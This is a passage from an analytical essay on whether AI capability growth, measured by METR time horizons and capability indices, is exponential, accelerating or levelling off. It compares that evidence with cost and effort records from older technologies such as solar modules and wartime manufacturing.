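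Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but METR finds them hard to design and to time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August it had added no more models. The series is therefore least precise at its recent end, where the competing curves differ most.

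### Four curves and their forecasts

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves for AI ability over time to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The analysis gives each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty, which depends on the time humans need plus a random part. Ability is on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic means superexponential growth, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve levels off.

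The four curves predicted left-out data about equally well. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
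| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three growing curves reach the one-month horizon within ten months of each other. They reach the 125-year horizon, a threshold from forecasts of fully automated coding, up to 31 months apart. Whether growth levels off matters far more, because it determines whether AI reaches either horizon.

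The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which agrees with METR's figure for the years since 2023. Intervals from this analysis are too narrow because it treats human completion times as exact.

The tie isn't complete, because within the power-law family the data favour faster-than-exponential growth over slower growth. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the starting assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

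A METR staff member replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend. The staff member guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer than before. But the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The staff member was right that the early data matter, but they show a change of pace around 2024 and don't favor any of the four curves. Moss did not fit a line with a break in it, the natural next candidate.

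The two sides also disagreed about reliability. Moss estimated that accounting for random differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length cuts 80% horizons to about a tenth of what METR reports. METR's staff answered that its method already captures most of that variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The answer affects the level of the curve, and therefore forecast dates, but not the doubling time.

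### The case for superexponential growth

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks superexponential growth in the time horizon is more likely than exponential growth. It argues that if AI systems can one day complete any task that humans can, however long, with at least an 80% chance of success, their 80% horizon will be infinite. An exponential never becomes infinite, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says many people are persuaded by the more intuitive argument that a system with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months.

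The argument depends on what makes long tasks hard for AI. They have more steps, and their hardest step is usually harder. If AI systems fail because they can't find the difficult idea, the horizon could rise sharply once they can. If they fail because errors accumulate, any fixed chance of an irreparable error at each step keeps the horizon finite. Each doubling of the horizon then requires halving the error rate, and there is no general reason for later halvings to be easier.

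Even if the horizon becomes infinite one day, the argument doesn't establish when growth must become faster than exponential. A horizon that grew exponentially until 2040 and then shot up would be consistent with it.

In the AI Futures model, a parameter called d sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. If research advances at a constant pace and the first doubling takes time T, the nth takes Td^(n−1). When d is below 1, the whole infinite series of doublings takes

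T/(1 − d)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months when d is 0.92 and after about 27 months when d is 0.85. If d is 1, growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite.

The forecasts are very sensitive to d, which sets the assumed curvature. With the model's default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast for artificial superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings chosen by hand to produce a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

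The past record gives a rough check on d. The horizon doubled 13.8 times in the 84 months between GPT-2 (about 3 seconds) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours). Over that period, a constant d of 0.92 per doubling would have shortened the doubling time from 9.8 months to 3.1, and a constant d of 0.85 would have shortened it from 14 months to 1.5. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three months. That matches 0.92 and is slower than 0.85 would imply, although the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 makes the comparison weak.

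A single change of pace in 2024 would also explain why recent doublings are shorter, but it leads to a very different forecast. If d stayed at 0.92, so that each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the next ten doublings would take about 28 months if the first took four. After a one-time change to four-month doublings, they would take 40 months, and the horizon would never become infinite.

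The newest points on the chart did not show further acceleration. Todd found that, at 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend since 2024 but well within its interval. At 80% success, it was on the trend or slightly below it.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, draw the opposite conclusion from METR's earlier data. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to their 50% horizons in minutes. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to slow, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

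Those errors are in squared minutes, so a few long horizons dominate them. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10%, or 16 minutes, gives a squared error of 256, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 100% gives only 16. A curve can therefore fit every model before 2024 badly and still score well.

The fitted sigmoid probably gives GPT-4 far too short a horizon. Its inflection point is on 6 June 2025, and the closest models on either side are o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. The curve must therefore pass near 100 minutes on that date, and its ceiling must be twice that, or about 200. If it also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 6 seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, some 50 times as long, but this miss adds only 28 to the sum of squared errors.

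METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so scoring both curves in raw minutes favors a sigmoid fitted to raw minutes. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 models is a total of about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes on the longest horizon would produce.

A ceiling of roughly 200 minutes is also a forecast, and later models exceeded it. On the same version of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, though its interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling. METR had published that figure in December 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint, Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks. Those tasks give longer horizons, 55% longer for GPT-5, and the same increase would raise the ceiling to around 310 minutes. The 12-hour estimate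 is more than twice that, and even the lowest estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table of alternative analyses, 320 minutes, is slightly above it.

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal consideration. They acknowledge that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, and that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. Moss's four-way tie supports that claim, even though their own sigmoid failed quickly.

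The paper also proposes a second model, which the later data do not refute so easily. It treats the horizon h as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason before answering:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, the base and reasoning terms are each a sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as gains from the base model ran out, and the combination looked like one continuous exponential.

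The two-component model's projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. A 12-hour horizon in February 2026 is therefore evidence against the single sigmoid but not against the two-component model. The two-component model has a lower mean squared error (204) than METR's, but it also has more constants, and Ge and colleagues do not regard the comparison as rigorous.

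They also prove that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In the case they prove, however, every component grows from the start, so the overall growth rate can only fall as components mature, whereas METR's growth rate rose after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that rise because its reasoning term switches on late, which the theorem does not cover.

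METR's suite stopped giving reliable values for the best models two months before the projections separate, so it can't show which projection is right. Scores from Anthropic's own benchmark index were still rising unusually fast in October 2026, which is indirect evidence against a plateau by that date. This evidence doesn't refute the model's larger point that, if progress comes from a succession of technologies, the trend continues only as long as new ones arrive.

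### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The kink in METR's data also appears in other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted models released over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, did best, while a single straight line did poorly. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the growth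 rate remains uncertain. Epoch also notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same months, so the split may not reflect reasoning alone.

The pair of lines has an advantage over the alternatives because it uses the information that a future model will be a reasoning model, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had. The result is therefore better evidence of what happened than of what anyone could have predicted.

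WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's rules, which allow five attempts and no external tools, don't reward the skills that developers have trained most. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes of pace.

Lewis's explanation is different: the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are best at these skills, so adding such benchmarks to a general index tilts it towards those models. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. In the ECI, their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024.

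Because the ECI divides by each test's slope, steeper tests exaggerate progress only where the index estimates their slopes too low. Its fitting method includes a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, and Lewis found that without the penalty, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If that ratio is right, the penalty inflates recent gains by about a third relative to earlier ones. This is far less than the two- to threefold change that Epoch found, so most of the apparent acceleration would have to come from the change of subject matter. Nobody has measured the effect of that change. Measuring it would require a fixed mix of tests that suits models from both 2022 and 2026, and Epoch names the shortage of such wide-ranging tests as the main limit on its analysis.

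Lewis sees a similar divide in METR's suite. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer, multi-step tasks. Scores begin to rise faster when models move from the first group to the second. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up at that point. Nguyen and Fithian found in the same data that difficulty barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. This would have a similar effect, because models crossed much of that range during 2024.

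Neither effect explains why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks, already beyond both the seam and the flat stretch. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three months. Using its lowest estimate in the table above, 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time is about five months. That is still shorter than the original trend's seven months, though the comparison uses only two models.

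The acceleration in hours is therefore probably real for the kinds of task METR tests, but it is much less clear whether general capability accelerated. The ECI and the time horizon both came to depend on harder, reasoning-heavy tasks just as reasoning models arrived, so they don't independently confirm each other. WeirdML doesn't settle the question either, because its steady trend fits Epoch's explanation and Lewis's equally well.

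If the acceleration came from reasoning training, it could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then use a sizeable fraction of compute, an argument much like Ord's.

### Measurements from late 2026

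The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

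A steady rise on a scale like the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a rise of about five ECI points. If that relationship still holds and Anthropic's index uses similar units, a rise 1.9 times as fast would cut the horizon's doubling time nearly in half.

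One year of faster growth could be a single jump or the start of a steeper trend. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes a single jump hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

The choice of baseline also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's wider range for the acceleration is a factor of 1.3 to 3. Naam attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with the leading developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice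 as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If that figure is right, the evidence for acceleration is considerably weaker across the industry than at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

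Data on everyday work give much lower horizons than the benchmarks. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he estimated a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

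A constant gap would change only the level of the curve, but a widening gap would mean that benchmark horizons also overstate growth in real work. However, the record covers only four months, and the set of tasks is not fixed. If staff hand over harder work as models improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

METR is also trying a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the humans are. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Unlike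 a time horizon, the measure doesn't need a supply of ever longer tasks, but one project and six models are too few to establish a trend.

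## Cost records from other technologies

The AI series in the previous section cover seven years at most, and compute, spending and research staff grew throughout. Cost records from older industries often run for decades. They measure progress by the price of one unit, such as a kilogram of a chemical or a watt of solar capacity. Price has a true zero, so its growth rates are meaningful. Researchers have used these records to test rival growth laws on many technologies at once.

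Two laws dominate the field. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that unit cost c falls exponentially with time t:

c = c₀e^(−mt)

Gordon Moore's own prediction concerned only the number of transistors on a chip. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, holds that unit cost is a power law of cumulative production Z, the total number of units ever made:

c = BZ^(−w)

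Here m, w, c₀ and B are constants. Early studies often found that each doubling of cumulative production cut cost by 20%, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32.

The laws have different practical consequences. A government subsidy for solar panels will make them cheaper to produce sooner if cost depends on cumulative production, but not if it depends only on time.

Some technologies follow neither law. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of energy. The price of coal, after inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Nuclear electricity has become two to three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

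### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become the same law when production grows exponentially. Suppose annual production has long grown at a continuous rate r. Cumulative production, the sum of all past production, then grows at the same rate:

Z = Z₀e^(rt)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = BZ₀^(−w) · e^(−wrt)

This is Moore's law with m = wr. The derivation also works in reverse. Solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/r, and putting that into Moore's law gives

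c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with w = m/r. Log cost therefore plots as a straight line against both time and log production, whichever law is true.

The identity holds closely for solar modules. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the three constants from 41 years of data. Cumulative production grew at a continuous rate of 0.318, or 37% a year, and the exponent w was 0.380, which means that cost fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Multiplying the two gives a predicted rate of decline of 0.1209, and the rate they measured directly from prices was 0.1213, or 11% a year.

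The laws give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that pace. If the pace changes, their forecasts differ, as the table shows for the cost of a module ten years later, relative to its starting cost.

| Growth in cumulative production | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 37% a year, as before | 30% | 30% |
| 17% a year (half the continuous rate) | 30% | 55% |
| 89% a year (twice the continuous rate) | 30% | 9% |

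The identity also makes a fitted exponent hard to interpret. In the same data, costs fell at similar rates, 1.3% a year for sodium and 1.5% for aluminium, but cumulative production grew by 1.2% a year for sodium and 5.6% for aluminium. Wright's law therefore gives sodium a 56% cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production and aluminium 17%. Sodium makers may have learned more from each doubling, or production may have had little to do with either decline. In the second case, the exponents differ mainly because the two markets grew at different rates.

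Fluctuations in production could help to separate the laws, but adding up past output smooths most of them away. If annual production grows at an average rate g with random variation of standard deviation σ, Lafond and colleagues show that the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation of about

σ√tanh(g/2)

The function tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when the growth rate g is small. With average growth of 10% a year, cumulative production varies less than a quarter as much as annual production, and its logarithm rises at a nearly constant rate.

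### Tests on past forecasts

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws for predicting cost, using 10 to 39 years of annual data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It tested the laws out of sample on every possible pair of forecast date and target date, and measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual cost.

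Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested Wright's law with a one-year delay and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production because large factories are cheaper to run per unit. Of the other two laws, one combined Wright's with Goddard's and the other combined Wright's with Moore's.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, while Moore's law and the combination of Wright's and Goddard's did worse over long ones. These differences were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs are than from choosing the right law.

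Nagy and colleagues dropped the combination of Wright's and Moore's laws from their main comparison because, although it fit past data well, its errors on new data were large and inconsistent. This is expected under Sahal's identity, because when production and time rise together, a fit can divide the change in cost between them in almost any proportion and match past data equally well. The arbitrary division then distorts the forecast.

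The exponents of Wright's law clustered tightly around the values that Sahal's identity predicts. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few exceptions to tell the laws apart.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. An ordinary trend line assumes that cost returns to the line after a shock. Their version treats cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock permanently shifts the level from which later changes start. The variance of a Moore's law forecast τ years ahead, in logarithms, is then

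K²(τ + τ²/n)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. For solar modules, K is 0.153. With 40 yearly changes, the 95% interval for a ten-year forecast runs from the central value divided by about 2.9 to the central value multiplied by about 2.9. With five yearly changes, the factor is about 5.2. Shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next, which widens both intervals.

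For Wright's law, the second term is multiplied by

r_f²/(r_p² + v)

where r_p and r_f are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and v is the variance of its past growth. If growth is constant, this factor is 1 and the two laws have the same formula for their errors. The more unevenly production grew in the past, the more precisely Wright's exponent can be estimated.

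Lafond and colleagues fitted both laws to six-year windows and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The two sets of forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate overall, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. Its forecasts also used the true future production figures, which nobody has when making a real forecast. Such a small advantage, obtained with those figures, is weak evidence that production drives cost.

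The tests are better evidence that cost trends persist, but the choice of technologies favors that result. Lafond and colleagues started from 53 technologies with a significant rate of improvement and kept only those with growing production. Coal would not have qualified, because its price has no trend. They warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias, because they come from published studies of falling costs.

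Long trends can also reverse. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. At least part of the rise came from pollution controls, which made the later plants a different product. Cheaper construction couldn't have lowered the cost of electricity indefinitely, because electricity from coal can't cost less than the coal burned to make it.

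### Does time matter more than effort?

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, argue that exponential improvement over time is the more fundamental law. They cite earlier work by Magee and colleagues in which performance grew exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not. If patents measure effort, exponential progress doesn't require exponentially growing effort.

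This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from cases where a possible input did not rise in step with time. But patents are only a rough measure of effort, and another input, such as production or research in neighbouring fields, may have kept growing exponentially. The finding weakens the case that one particular input drives progress, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if all inputs stalled.

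The two laws can also tie when neither fits well. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) fitted both to the working lives of spacecraft sent to other bodies in the solar system. The typical errors were almost identical, at 2.485 for Moore's law and 2.459 for Wright's. Lifespans improved dramatically until the 1990s and little after that. They doubled every seven years over the whole record, but only every 17 years for NASA missions since about 1990. This slowdown is visible on the chart, but comparing the two laws could not reveal it.

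### War production as a natural experiment

Breaking the tie requires production that changes abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. The reason matters because lower prices raise sales. If cost falls for some outside reason and buyers respond, production will rise even if manufacturers learn nothing from making more.

A model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how misleading this can be. Suppose cost falls at a rate a through outside progress, and also falls by w per cent for each 1% rise in cumulative production. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price, and rises by ε per cent for each 1% fall in price. A fit of Wright's law will then find the exponent

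(a + wd)/(aε + d)

If there is no learning, so that w is zero, and a and d are both 5% a year and ε is 1, the fitted exponent is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. Cost would seem to fall by 29% with each doubling of production, although production had no effect on it.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended on military needs. Price was one of the government's 12 criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three set in March 1942. Production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply increase with time.

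Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling even as monthly output shrank, which counts against Goddard's law. Labour per vehicle fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, as Wright's law predicts.

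For the full analysis, the study assembled three sets of data and estimated how much of each month's change in cost went with growth in cumulative production and how much with time alone:

change in log cost = −a − w × change in log cumulative production

| Data | Coverage | Average monthly fall in cost | Exponent w | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 0.217 | 33% |
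| Unit cost | 523 military products, two dates each | 0.8% | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 indices, 7 used in the estimate | 0.8% | 0.106 | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by an average of 20.1% a month. Multiplying that rate by the exponent of 0.217 gives 4.4 of the 6.6 percentage points. Time accounts for the other 2.2 points, a third of the total. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that production and time contributed roughly equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also describes the proportions as roughly similar.

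The "roughly equal" shares range from one-third to three-fifths, and the labour estimate depends heavily on the method. The figures above come from month-to-month changes. When the study instead compared the levels of cost, production and time, the monthly trend fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. With the same average figures, time's share would be about 6%. The estimated effect of production changed less between methods, with an exponent of 0.217 by one and 0.304 by the other.

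The contract prices provide the weakest support. The effect of production is not statistically significant once the estimate includes time, and it disappears if the estimate allows each branch of the military its own trend. The results also depend on how much manufacturers are assumed to have produced before the war, although the study finds that no plausible assumption raises time's share above about 70%.

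The war only partly separated cumulative production from time. The correlation between them was still between 0.59 and 0.86, though this was lower than the values above 0.9 in earlier data from the chemical industry. Cumulative production may also stand in for other causes, because manufacturers were adding machinery as they gained experience and the study had no monthly figures on research for each product. The study also cites a detailed history of one Boeing bomber plant, where productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

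"Time" in these estimates means every improvement that did not depend on a product's own production, including ideas from other factories. In the labour data, these improvements lowered hours per unit by more than 20% a year, too fast for ordinary peacetime progress. The shares therefore describe a wartime economy and do not apply as constants to other industries.

### What carries over to AI

Training compute and METR's time horizon rose together, so an elasticity fitted to them is as hard to interpret as the exponents for sodium and aluminium. Even a run of accurate forecasts based on compute wouldn't show that compute caused the trend, because forecasts based on the date alone would have been about as accurate.

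The war study also shows that both causes can contribute. The growth-rate rule then gains a constant term for time, and when growth in the input slows, progress slows by a smaller proportion. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months and the growth rate of compute then halves. If compute accounts for the whole trend, the doubling time becomes eight months. If it accounts for half, the doubling time becomes 5.3 months, and if it accounts for none, the doubling time stays at four.

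A slowdown in compute growth would show which of these is right only if something other than AI progress caused it. A chip shortage that limited all developers, however well their models sold, would resemble the change in wartime orders. If developers instead cut spending because new models had disappointed customers, the slowdown wouldn't settle the question, because weak progress would have caused it.

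AI researchers have better evidence than historians of manufacturing in one respect, because they can vary compute directly in scaling experiments. No one can rerun the history of solar panels with half the production.

The comparison is weaker on the output side. Nagy and colleagues accepted only products whose functional unit stayed the same, so that earlier and later costs were comparable. Frontier AI models are valuable because they do things that earlier models could not. The closest equivalent to a unit cost is the price of a fixed level of AI performance, which doesn't measure how fast the best models improve. The regularities in industrial costs are therefore some reason to expect the price of existing abilities to keep falling, but they offer little guidance on the time horizon or the ECI.

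Cumulative production also has no clear meaning for AI. It could be the total compute used for training, the number of models trained or the amount of text they have generated for customers, and these can grow at different rates. Wartime factories mostly made thousands of copies of a fixed design, while AI developers train a new design once and then copy it at almost no cost. Wright's law is usually explained by learning through repetition, which may apply to running AI models cheaply but is less obviously relevant to inventing better ones.

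## Whether compute, money and research effort have kept pace

Wright's law uses past production as its input. Several studies record other inputs alongside the results, such as the operations a program performed or the research behind a technology. These records show whether steady progress came from steady or exponentially growing effort.

### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, traced the computing power used for chess and Go programs, American weather forecasts, protein-folding predictions and the oil company BP's search for offshore wells. They counted operations (for chess, positions examined per second) instead of dollars, because a dollar buys far more computing each year. Within each field, each tenfold increase in computing power went with roughly the same gain in performance.

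| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Annual growth in computing power | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 31 | 0.88 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 104 | 0.49 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 51% | 22 | 0.94 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 5 | 0.87 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 33 | 0.85 |

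In the weather record, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the forecast error by about the same amount, which is a logarithmic return. Growth of 51% a year multiplies computing power about 100 million times over 45 years. On a logarithmic scale, each year's growth is 0.18 of a tenfold increase, so it should cut the error by about 0.06 degrees, or 2.7 degrees over the 45 years. The actual error fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The two figures have to be close, because the slope used to calculate the expected fall comes from the same record.

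The evidence on proteins and oil is weaker. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate computing power, and the estimated growth rate of 145% is not statistically different from zero. The oil result comes from one company, BP. Thompson and colleagues dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate often jumped between 0 and 100%. BP's gain of 43 points for each tenfold increase in computing power also depends on a second estimate, that its success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year with fixed computing power as the easier wells ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, enough to offset about 10 of those 14 points. Because computing power rose over time, an error in one estimate shifts the other.

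Thompson and colleagues treat R² as the share of progress due to computing power, which leaves 12% in chess for everything else. This counts the effects of anything that improved alongside computing power, above all better algorithms, as effects of computing power. They cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on a single 1994 desktop machine, would have matched Garry Kasparov several years before IBM's Deep Blue did with vastly more computing power. They base their argument for cause and effect on engineering tests. American forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not how much of the historical progress it caused.

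The paper contrasts these logarithmic returns with the power law that economists usually assume. But power laws with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11 fit the data about as well, so the paper's own tables support a weaker conclusion. In chess and Go, the power-law fit has no clear meaning because it takes the logarithm of Elo ratings, which have no true zero. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four, so the odds grew roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6. Computing power grew 38% a year, so the odds grew about 21% a year.

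More computing power doesn't always cost more money. The cost of the systems behind leading chess programs peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while the programs kept improving. In Go, costs jumped in 2008, when MoGo's developers started using supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. If hardware stops getting cheaper, the cost of each gain will rise in proportion to the computing power it needs, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

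### Research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress with research effort. They split a growth rate into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

In their best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an earlier draft of their paper, puts the decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to an 18-fold decline over 43 years.

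As the blog Nintil explains, the method takes the yearly progress as given and calculates what it cost, for example in research spending. Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so their number of researchers is how many the money could have hired, not a headcount. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as researchers, and so does spending on goals other than density, such as lower power use.

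An 18-fold fall in research productivity is consistent with large returns to extra effort. Density grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year and effort at about 7%, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which is a power law with an exponent near 5. Research productivity here means the growth rate per researcher, so it falls whenever effort has to rise to keep the growth rate steady. Forethought reports similar returns for computing hardware. The cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high.

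Bloom and colleagues found the same rising effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* adds evidence from other papers, and Nintil mentions a follow-up that found the same outside the United States. In these cases, research effort did keep pace. Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth to large increases in effort that offset its falling productivity, so growth would slow if effort stopped rising.

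### Whether productivity grows in a straight line

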